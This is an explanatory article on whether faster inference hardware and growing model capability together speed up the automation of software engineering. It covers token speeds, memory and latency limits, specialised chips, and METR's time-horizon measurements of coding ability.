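# How AI model speed and capability together affect the pace of software-engineering automation

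## The claim that speed and capability compound, and the terms it uses

Language models write a growing share of new software, mostly as coding agents, in which a program lets the model read files, write code, run commands and act on the results until the job is finished. The models can take on longer and harder work than they could a year ago. Researchers track this improvement through the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The machines that run the models have also become faster at producing text. Some writers conclude from these two trends that AI will automate software engineering sooner than the trend in capability alone would suggest.

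In its simplest form, the claim is that gains in speed and capability multiply. Suppose a model can handle twenty kinds of software job, with one copy working on each kind, and each copy finishes one job a day. Together the copies finish twenty jobs a day. If the model's successor handles forty kinds, again with one copy on each, and needs half a day per job, its copies finish eighty jobs a day, four times as many, because both scope and speed have doubled.

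That much is hard to dispute, but it describes only what the models could do. A project may still ship no sooner if it also needs sixty kinds of job that no model can handle, because those take as long as before.

### Three meanings of "compound"

Writers who say that speed and capability compound do not all mean the same thing, and evidence for one meaning may give little support to another.

The *Timelines Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, builds this multiplication into its definition of a "superhuman coder". It defines one as an AI system that a company could run, on 5% of its computing budget, as thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. Thirty times thirty is 900, so on paper the company gains the coding labour of 900 top engineers for every research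 engineer it employs. Each task must take a thirtieth of the time, however fast the system writes or "thinks", so a model that writes a thousand times faster than an engineer but spends most of the day waiting for tests to run could fail to meet the definition.

Conversion means using speed to gain capability. A fast model can reason for longer before it answers, or try a task several times and keep the best attempt, and still finish as soon as a slower model would. The software developer Martin Alderson expects agents to make five to ten attempts at a task in parallel, with a partly automatic evaluation choosing which one the developer sees. He grants that slow models can do this too, but says that waiting one to ten minutes breaks up the work, and that at 2,000 tokens per second (a token is about three quarters of a word) developers could hand over far more complicated tasks without slowing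 down. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern goes further in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, saying that ten copies of a model running in parallel, plus one more to pick the best result, would be equivalent to a model roughly ten times bigger and smarter. Gwern gives no measurement to support that ratio and concedes that the gain fades when the attempts are too similar.

The most ambitious of these ideas is feedback, in which faster agents help a laboratory build its next model sooner, and that model, which is more capable and perhaps faster, speeds up work on its successor. Cerebras' *Why the AI Race Shifted to Speed* (2026) bases its case for this on two disclosures. OpenAI's engineers used early versions of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to debug that model's own training, and Anthropic's staff worked with a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster before the company sold it.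 Cerebras concludes that, all else being equal, the laboratory with the fastest inference will reach the next frontier model first. Cerebras makes chips for fast inference, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and neither disclosure includes a measure of how much sooner a model arrived. The company also points to Anthropic's price for the faster version, which is six times the base rate. This shows that Anthropic expects some customers to value speed highly, but not how much those customers gain from it.

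Forecasters who combine these ideas can easily count the same gain twice. Suppose a model becomes ten times faster and an agent uses the extra speed to attempt each task ten times in a row. The agent will probably succeed more often, but it will finish no sooner than before, so a forecaster who counts the higher success rate cannot also count a tenfold speed-up.

### Tokens, and a sense of scale

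As a rule of thumb for English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates one token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with about 75 words. Code takes more tokens per character than prose.

A person reads about 250 words per minute. In *Why We Need More Compute for Inference*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, converts this to about 6 tokens per second. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic claims that a chip his company, Taalas, built around one small model generates 17,000 tokens per second per user, nearly 3,000 times reading speed. At that rate, a 100,000-word novel would take about eight seconds to generate and most of a working day to read.

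Nobody needs text at that rate to read it. Alderson says in *Speed vs intelligence* that he can keep up with at most about 100 tokens per second, even when skimming. When he tried a coding tool at about 2,000, he found that "the bottleneck very quickly becomes you". He was tempted to accept everything, and the results were terrible. Ng argues for going faster because agents produce most of their output for themselves. An agent that plans, uses tools and revises its own work may generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before it shows a person anything. Speed far beyond reading pace is therefore useful where something other than a reader checks the output, such as a test suite or another model.

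Users never see many of those tokens. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI counts and bills these hidden steps as output. Any comparison of speed should account for them, because the time a model takes on a task depends on how much it writes as well as how fast. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and the services that run them, calculates time per task from both quantities, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that needs 20,000 tokens at 100 per second takes 200 seconds, while one that runs twice as fast but needs 80,000 tokens takes 400 seconds.

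### Prefill and decode, output speed and throughput

Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and it has two phases. During prefill, the hardware processes the input tokens in parallel, since they are all available from the start, and stores the intermediate results in the key-value cache. During decode, the model generates its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. Cai, Frye and colleagues (2026), in *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents*, describe the models behind coding agents as processing input in parallel and generating output in sequence. A thousand extra input tokens usually add little to the wait, while a thousand extra output tokens ordinarily require a thousand more steps. *EdgeAgent* (2026), a paper on running agents on personal computers, notes that decode often accounts for most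 of the total delay.

"Tokens per second" can refer to output speed, the rate at which one user or agent receives tokens, or to throughput, the rate at which a machine produces them for all its users together. A machine that serves 100 users at 50 tokens per second each has an output speed of 50 tokens per second and a throughput of 5,000.

Speed for each user and total throughput often conflict. Processing many requests in one batch raises throughput because the requests share the work of reading the model's weights, but SemiAnalysis warns in *Throughput* that each user may then receive tokens more slowly. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, treats the choice as a trade-off between speed for one user and cost per token. Better engineering can still improve both speed and throughput. Cai and colleagues at the cloud company Modal tuned their service for the open model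 Kimi K2.6 and report 2.8 times the output speed and 5.6 times the throughput.

The multiplication form of the claim depends on throughput to run thirty times as many agents and on output speed, among other things, to make each agent thirty times faster. A reported record in one does not show whether the other has improved.

Published speed figures also need care because definitions vary. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, says that implementers and researchers use "throughput" and "tokens per second" inconsistently. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* changed its own definition of output speed to include the wait for the first token. If a service pauses for five seconds and then delivers 1,000 tokens in ten, its speed is 100 tokens per second counted from the first token,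 but 67 over the full fifteen seconds. The new definition excludes the time that tools take to run, so it still does not measure how fast an agent works.

### The loop of a coding agent

A tool call is one action that an agent takes outside the model. Tom's Hardware's *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* shows a typical tool, a few lines of Python that let the model run a build or a project's tests. The model writes a call to run the tests, and the surrounding program runs them and adds the results to the model's input. The model then reads the results, edits a file and calls the tests again, repeating this until they pass or it stops trying.

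Each round therefore mixes reading, writing and waiting. *AgentServe* (2026) describes a session as one long prefill for the instructions and the user's request, followed by many short ones as tool results arrive, with a brief burst of decoding after each. A delay in any burst postpones the next tool call and everything after it. The reading can far outweigh the writing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models agent requests as 25,000 or even 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, and *Mix-Quant* (2026) argues that repeated prefill is often the more critical part of an agent's inference cost. How much prefill a server must repeat depends on how much it keeps in the cache. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of commercial inference services.

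People waiting for a result care about wall-clock time, which runs from start to finish and includes all pauses. It depends partly on whether the work is serial or parallel. Serial steps must wait for earlier ones, while separate copies of a model can do parallel steps at the same time. Decoding is serial within one answer. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* notes that generating tokens in sequence is the hard part, and that handling many requests at once is much easier. Gwern's ten parallel attempts therefore need ten times the throughput but no increase in output speed, and ten slow copies would be enough for anyone willing to wait. Extra copies cannot speed up a long chain of reasoning in the same way, because its later steps depend on earlier ones.

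Much debugging is serial too, because what to try next depends on what the last test revealed. *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) retells how Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, tracked down a fault in a graphics driver with help from an AI. Finding the one-line fix took 24 debugging patches and 18 restarts of the kernel, the core of the operating system. A faster model could have written the patches sooner, but the machine would have taken just as long to restart.

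### What "automation" can mean

Claims about automating software engineering rest on at least three different measures, and they can move quite independently.

The share of code that models write is the easiest measure of automation to count. Cerebras reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said AI had written all of his code for over two months and Claude Code had written roughly 90% of its own codebase. Such figures come from the developers themselves and don't measure how much time people spent instructing the agent and checking its code.

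A stricter measure is the share of tasks that a model completes without human help. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that the news site VentureBeat planted five kinds of fault in a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave several models three attempts to fix each one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 10 of its 15 attempts and the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 passed 9. No model solved the hardest case, in which two faults masked each other. Fifteen attempts are too few to rank the two leaders. The test also gave the models a written report of each error, whereas in a working team somebody has to decide which errors matter. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* makes a related objection to the AI 2027 forecast, that real software engineering takes a good deal of intelligence in setting priorities and communicating with teammates,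 even within a single project.

The change in working software delivered matters most to the economy, but it is the hardest measure to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. According to Cerebras, three engineers at OpenAI used its coding agent to produce a million lines of code in five months, about a tenth of the time that writing the product by hand would have taken. The time saving, unlike the line count, is a claim about delivery, and it depends on an estimate because nobody wrote the product by hand for comparison.

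An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A team needs ten working days to ship a feature: two to write the code, and eight to agree on what it should do, review it, test it and release it. An agent takes over the coding and finishes within an hour, so models now write 100% of the team's code. The feature ships after about eight days, so the team delivers roughly 25% more in a year. If reviewers need an extra day because none of them wrote the code, the gain shrinks to about 11%. The share of features completed without a person is still zero. A model ten times faster would save the team less than an hour per feature.

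## How fast models generate tokens, and what limits them

A language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. A dense model uses all of its weights to generate each token. The chip reads the weights from memory and multiplies them with its current representation of the text, and the result determines the next token. It must read the weights again for every token because they are far too large for the small, fast memory beside its arithmetic circuits. When a chip serves only one user, reading the weights takes much longer than multiplying them. The number of tokens it can generate per second is therefore at most its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can read per second) divided by the bytes it must read for each token.

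Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 16 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, reads 4.8 terabytes (TB) per second, so it can read the whole model 300 times a second and generate at most 300 tokens per second. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports an actual speed of about 230 tokens per second, based on Nvidia's own data. If that figure is for two-byte parameters, the chip reaches about three quarters of the limit set by its memory. Storing each parameter in one byte would raise the limit to 600 tokens per second, and half a byte would raise it to 1,200, but either could make the answers worse.

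Prefill avoids this limit because the chips read the weights once for all the input tokens. Epoch AI estimated the time for both phases for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. In theory, the rack takes about 1 millisecond to process 8,000 input tokens and 868 milliseconds to generate 1,000 output tokens, so each output token takes roughly 7,000 times as long as each input token.

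### What happens when users share a machine

Moving weights takes up almost all of the time per token, about 868 microseconds, whether the rack serves one user or a hundred. Each extra user adds only about half a microsecond per token, to read that user's own key-value cache, so operators have good reason to serve many users at once. Epoch AI estimates that throughput on this rack keeps rising until about 870 people share it. After that, arithmetic becomes the limit, and each new user only slows the others. With 25,000 tokens of input per request, which is closer to what coding agents send, the rack reaches that point at about 130 users.

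Real machines slow down well before the theoretical crossover. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* cites two runs of the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro from a public set of benchmarks. A lone user on Nvidia B300 chips received 216 tokens per second and waited 0.35 seconds for the first one. When 64 requests shared a system of B200 chips, each received 40 tokens per second after a wait of 4.25 seconds. Total output was about twelve times as high in the shared run, but each user's speed was less than a fifth as high. The B300 is the newer chip, so sharing doesn't explain the whole difference.

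Some of the largest numbers in chip marketing are throughput figures. AMD says its MI455X chip produces 21,333 tokens per second running DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* explains that the test made all the requests available together and prioritized total output over response time, so no single user would receive tokens that fast.

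### Why faster memory brings less speed than it promises

For a model that fits on one chip, ten times the memory bandwidth raises the maximum generation speed tenfold. Large models need many chips, which have to wait for each other. Erdil divides the time for one pass through a model into arithmetic, reading and writing memory, sending data between chips, and latency, which is the fixed delay that comes with each operation, however little data it handles. These partly overlap, since a chip can load one set of weights while it multiplies another.

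Latency matters so much because operators speed up large models by splitting each layer across several chips, so that each chip has fewer weights to read. The chips must then combine their partial results before the next layer can start. On an Nvidia DGX H100 server, one common method of doing this takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. A model with 80 layers and two such exchanges per layer would spend at least 4.8 milliseconds per token on them, which would limit it to about 208 tokens per second even if its memory were infinitely fast.

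The amount of data in each exchange is rarely the bottleneck. Erdil calculates that network bandwidth limits speed more than latency does only when an exchange exceeds about 10 megabytes. A model that passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers per token would reach that size only with a batch of 500 or more, which nobody who wants fast service would run.

Splitting a model by layers, with each chip handling a few and passing its result to the next, requires fewer exchanges between chips. But it doesn't generate tokens any faster for a single user, because the chips work in turn. Erdil finds it useful mainly for fitting a large model into memory, and generally inefficient on the H100 above about 42 tokens per second.

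Epoch AI's later work on Kimi supports the emphasis on latency. Its researchers fitted their calculation to 111 benchmark runs of a closely related model and found that the chips used only 30% of their nominal memory bandwidth and lost a further 5 milliseconds per token to fixed delays. Together, these lower the ceiling for the GB200 rack with a single user from about 1,150 tokens per second to about 127. The fixed delays make up more than half of the resulting time per token, and faster memory would not reduce them.

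With no latency, operators could keep adding chips, and each doubling of the cost per token would quadruple the speed. Actual prices rise much faster with speed. Anthropic charges six times as much for 2.5 times the speed, so its price rises roughly with the square of the speed. Anthropic may be basing its price on what customers will pay rather than on what the service costs, but the price is consistent with further speed gains becoming more expensive.

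When Erdil includes latency, the speed of a dense model falls roughly with the square root of its number of parameters and rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth. A model four times as large runs at about half the speed. Ten times the bandwidth gives about 2.2 times the speed, and getting ten times the speed from bandwidth alone would take a thousandfold increase. Erdil offers this rule only for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

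Even so, it is a useful check on hardware announcements. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* reports that Amazon's Trainium4 chip, due in the second half of 2027, should have ten times the 4-bit computing power of its predecessor and five times the memory bandwidth. That increase in bandwidth implies about 1.7 times the speed for a large dense model.

Capacity is growing much faster than that. Epoch AI tracks it with an Inference Performance Index, which Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in its cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6 times by this measure in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but only 2.6 times in raw 8-bit computing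 power.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the same work, reports that one Nvidia GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, while the next chip, the VR200, should have only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. These are modelled values, and when Epoch AI tested the GB300 with the open model Kimi K3, it measured about half the predicted throughput. The index counts simultaneous requests, so a 4.6-fold rise lets the world run 4.6 times as many agents without making any of them faster.

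### Ways round the limit, and what they cost

Speculative decoding generates several tokens for each reading of the weights. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process input. It accepts them up to the first one that differs from its own prediction. The text is as good as before, and the draft model takes very little compute. Erdil estimates that the method can up to double speed for the same cost. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is about three times the decode throughput at a fixed batch size, but only 1.6 to 2 times overall because the method doesn't speed up prefill. Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so it stops improving throughput once the machine has no spare capacity.

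A mixture-of-experts model reads fewer weights because most of them are divided into blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few experts for each token. According to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026), Amazon's Ergo, an open model released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for any one token. It selects 8 of 256 experts each time, plus one that it always uses. When serving a single user, Ergo reads a twentieth of its weights for each token.

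Much of that advantage disappears when many people share the machine, because their tokens use different experts. If 100 users each need a random 8 of the 256 experts, the machine must read about 96% of them at every step. Each read serves all 100 users, so the design is still economical, but every user waits while the machine reads nearly the whole model. The operator also needs enough memory for all the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, yet its weights take up about 1.56 TB.

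A hobbyist's home-built machine shows that generation speed depends on memory. Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* describes how the builder ran a compressed Kimi K3 at 2.20 tokens per second from Optane, an unusually slow kind of memory. Moving just under half of the model into ordinary working memory raised the speed by 41%, to 3.11 tokens per second, with the same processors and model.

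Chips such as the H200 keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor. Memory built into the processor, known as SRAM, is much faster but takes up so much silicon that a normal chip can hold little of it. Cerebras gets around this by making one chip from an entire silicon wafer. The chip gives off 15 kilowatts of heat. Groq also relies on SRAM but connects many smaller chips. In Artificial Analysis tests cited by heise online, Llama 3.1 8B ran at 1,936 tokens per second on Cerebras' hardware, 609 on Groq's and 230 on the H200.

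The Trainium3SR chip, which Amazon announced on the same day as Ergo, trades memory capacity for speed by using on-chip SRAM and no HBM. Hardwareluxx reports 512 GB of SRAM and 41 petabytes per second of bandwidth, apparently for a complete system. That is about 71 times the bandwidth of the GB200 rack in Epoch AI's example, with a twenty-sixth of the memory capacity. At half a byte per parameter, Ergo's weights alone would need 550 GB, so Amazon presumably spreads the model over more than one system or compresses it further. The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026) reports only that a group of the chips can hold an entire model.

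Each user's cache also takes up memory. A request with 128,000 tokens of context would need about 4 GB on Kimi K2.6, and coding agents often send requests that long. Long contexts therefore reduce the number of users who can share a system with so little memory.

Amazon uses its older Trainium3 chips for prefill, which needs arithmetic more than bandwidth, and then passes the work over the network to its new Trainium3SR chips for decoding. Ergo reaches 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the two together, according to Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. These are Amazon's figures, and the faster service is in limited preview. The operator must buy the two kinds of chip in the right proportion, and some will stand idle whenever the mix of prefill and decoding changes. Operators with one kind of chip can get part of the benefit by having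 it prefill one batch of requests while it waits for the weights needed to decode another.

Diffusion models generate many tokens at once rather than one at a time. They start from a rough version of a whole stretch of text and improve it over several passes, so each reading of the weights advances every token in the stretch. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Mercury 2.5 770 tok/s Benchmark* that Artificial Analysis measured Mercury 2.5, a diffusion model, at about 780 tokens per second. Switching an existing model to diffusion is harder for an operator than adding a draft model, because the model has to be trained to write that way.

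### Hardwired chips

The most extreme approach is Taalas's HC1 chip, which has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. This removes the HBM and most of the traffic between memory and processor. Heise online's journalists reached almost 16,000 tokens per second with the company's public chatbot, so the 17,000 that Taalas claims is at least roughly right for this model.

Taalas's chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B, although customers can adjust the context length and add small modifications to the weights. Taalas also had to compress the weights into a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit formats, which it admits reduces quality somewhat. Llama 3.1 8B was already a small model when it was released. A compressed version runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer for hobbyists.

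A figure of 12,000 tokens per second circulates for DeepSeek R1 on Taalas hardware, but it is best treated as a projection until somebody shows the system running. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it would need 84 chips with the HC1's capacity. Taalas' product page lists only the HC1, running only Llama 3.1 8B, and describes no system that large.

The plans for the next chip, HC2, are not quite clear either. Early in 2026, heise online reported that Taalas would use it for a frontier model and deploy it in the winter. By August, SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) said HC2 was intended for models of about 20 billion parameters. Both reports could be true if Taalas spreads a frontier model over many chips. At 20 billion parameters per chip, Kimi K3 would need 140 chips.

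AMD agreed to buy Taalas on August 6, 2026, for an undisclosed price, subject to regulatory approval. AMD intends to combine Taalas's technology with its own programmable chips. *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference*, by Harold, describes one way this might work, suggested by the industry commentator Yao Jinxin. Hardwired circuits would hold the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, which don't change after training, while a programmable chip handled the attention calculations and the cache. Harold expects the final division to differ but thinks the principle is sound. However, such a system would have to pass data between the two kinds of chip in every layer, which would add latency that hardwiring a small model on one chip avoids.

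The other difficulty is that models go out of date. Taalas says it needs about two months to turn a new model into a chip design, partly because only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. SiliconANGLE calls this the tape-out time. Tape-out normally means sending the finished design to the factory, so manufacture and installation would take additional time.

Two months is already longer than the best model typically keeps its lead. The median model to top Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has stayed there for about seven weeks, but the time varies widely. OpenAI's o1 led for 15 weeks from December 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then led for little more than two. A team that began designing its chip on the day a new leader came out would typically still be working on it when another model took the lead.

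A model can still be useful after losing first place. The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a chip that arrives two months after its model is a little over 2 points behind the top score, and one that arrives after six months is 7 points behind. For comparison, the gap between o1 and o3, which OpenAI released four months apart, was about 4 points. A laboratory that hardwired its own model could shorten the lag by starting before the public release. The lag looks tolerable for high-volume routine work, but much less so for anyone who needs the best model available.

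### Speeds on offer, and the models that reach them

The fastest models are the weakest. The table marks which figures come from the companies that sell the service and which come from measurements by others.

| Model and service | Kind of model | Tokens per second per user | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia chips | Large open model | 40 with 64 requests, 216 with one | Benchmark runs on two different chips |
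| Claude Opus 4.6, fast version | Older Anthropic model | 2.5 times its ordinary speed | Company claim |
| Ergo on Trainium3 | Large open model | 400 | Company claim |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | Older OpenAI model | Up to 750 | Company claim |
| Mercury 2.5 | Diffusion model | About 780 | Independent measurement |
| Xiaomi MiMo UltraSpeed | Fast version of an open model | About 1,000 | Company claim |
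| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Smaller version of an older coding model | Over 1,000 | Company claim |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Cerebras | Small model from 2024 | 1,936 | Independent measurement |
| Ergo on Trainium3 and Trainium3SR | Large open model | Up to 2,200 | Company claim, limited preview |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas HC1 | Small model from 2024, heavily compressed | About 17,000 | Company claim; almost 16,000 in a press test |

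Dotson notes that models of similar capacity to Ergo generally run at less than half its 400 tokens per second. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the top two models in its index in November 2026 were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither is in the table, so none of the table's speeds can be combined with the capability of the best models.

Comparing the speed of Llama 3.1 8B on different chips shows the effect of hardware with the model held nearly constant. It runs about eight times as fast on Cerebras as on the H200, and almost nine times as fast on the HC1 as on Cerebras, though with some loss of quality on the HC1. Amazon's new chip makes Ergo 5.5 times as fast. For a job in which Ergo reads a million tokens and writes 200,000, tradingcenter.it's *Amazon lancia Ergo e Trainium3SR* puts the cost at $1.60 at the standard rate. Writing the 200,000 tokens would take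 a little over eight minutes at 400 tokens per second and about a minute and a half at 2,200. Amazon has not yet announced a price for the faster version.

### Could a frontier model reach tens of thousands of tokens per second?

At 20,000 tokens per second, a model has 50 microseconds for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, or 52 GB at half a byte each, so at that speed its hardware would have to read about one petabyte per second. The GB200 rack offers a little over half of that. Amazon's SRAM system has about forty times as much, which suggests that engineers could solve the bandwidth problem by paying for enough on-chip memory.

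Latency is much harder to overcome. If the model had 60 layers, each would have less than a microsecond for all its work, including any exchange between chips, but a single exchange on the H100 server takes at least 30 microseconds. Speculative decoding at three tokens per pass would raise the limit to 2.5 microseconds per layer, but conventional servers would still take more than ten times that long.

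Amazon's own numbers suggest that the problem persists on specialised hardware. At 2,200 tokens per second, Ergo takes about 455 microseconds per token. Fetching the active weights, at half a byte per weight, would account for about 40 microseconds of that, even if only one in sixty of the system's chips were reading at any moment because the layers run one after another. Something other than memory takes up the rest, most likely communication and waiting between chips.

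Erdil's square-root rule gives another rough estimate. Scaled from the HC1's 17,000 tokens per second on an 8-billion-parameter model, it gives about 4,700 tokens per second for a model the size of Kimi K3 if only the 104 billion active parameters are counted, and about 900 if all 2.8 trillion are. The rule describes dense models on ordinary chips, so applying it to hardwired circuits is doubtful, but the 2,200 tokens per second that Amazon claims for a somewhat smaller model falls between the two estimates.

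A few thousand tokens per second therefore looks realistic for a model near the frontier, at a higher price. Tens of thousands would require chips to exchange data more than ten times faster, or a frontier model small enough to fit on very few chips. Both are physically possible, but the speeds published up to early December 2026 don't show that anyone has achieved either.

Even then, short answers would not arrive much sooner unless the wait for the first token also shrank. *Streaming TTFT Benchmark* (Ganglani, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon took 290 milliseconds to produce its first token. A model running at 20,000 tokens per second could write 5,800 tokens in that time.

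## How fast models are improving at software tasks

The most widely used measure of AI capability at software work is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed it because rapid progress on benchmarks gave little idea of what models could do in practice. The time horizon expresses capability as a length of task, such as a two-hour job, which most people can understand more easily than a score of 60% on a coding test.

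### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained and has a clear goal, so a program can check the result.

To measure how long each task takes a person, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete it as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, so the slow attempt has less influence than it would on the ordinary average of two and a half. Where METR has no reliable times, as with most of the long tasks, people estimate them.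 When METR (2026) released the current set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Each model then attempts every task six to eight times, inside a program that gives it tools, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other, so four tasks from one family count as much as two unrelated ones.

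Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. On a logarithmic scale, one hour is as far from two as ten hours are from twenty. The formula that METR (2026) gave in a March analysis is equivalent to this one:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. METR fits h and β to each model's results. For a task of length h, t / h is 1 and the predicted chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The predicted chance is 80% when (t / h)^β is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

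### Reading a horizon off the curve

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of almost exactly 12 hours. METR's results for it imply a β of about 0.6, and the formula then gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The curve crosses 80% at about 1 hour 10 minutes, so for the model to succeed four times out of five, tasks can be only about a tenth as long as the headline figure suggests. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

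A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

The gap between the two horizons was smaller for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that on METR's older set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, about five and a half times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The wider gap for Opus 4.6 may partly reflect how METR fits the curve. A logistic curve predicts near-perfect success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and the fit becomes flatter to allow for those failures. A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon and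 lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
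|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

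The values for models up to Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, before a correction by METR lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the one for Mythos Preview. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026.

Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about two-hundredfold in just under three years, doubling every four and a half months on average. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, after seeing the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative, though she also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

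### Why the doubling times differ

METR has published doubling times ranging from 89 days to about seven months, calculated over different periods and on two sets of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, current tasks | Growth per year at the current-task rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
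| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

In the row that starts in 2019, METR used its older results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both columns because it had not run those models on the new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a figure of about four months, which matches the fit since 2023 on current tasks.

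Measuring from a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time because growth has been faster in recent years. The doubling time also depends on the tasks used. With the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall.

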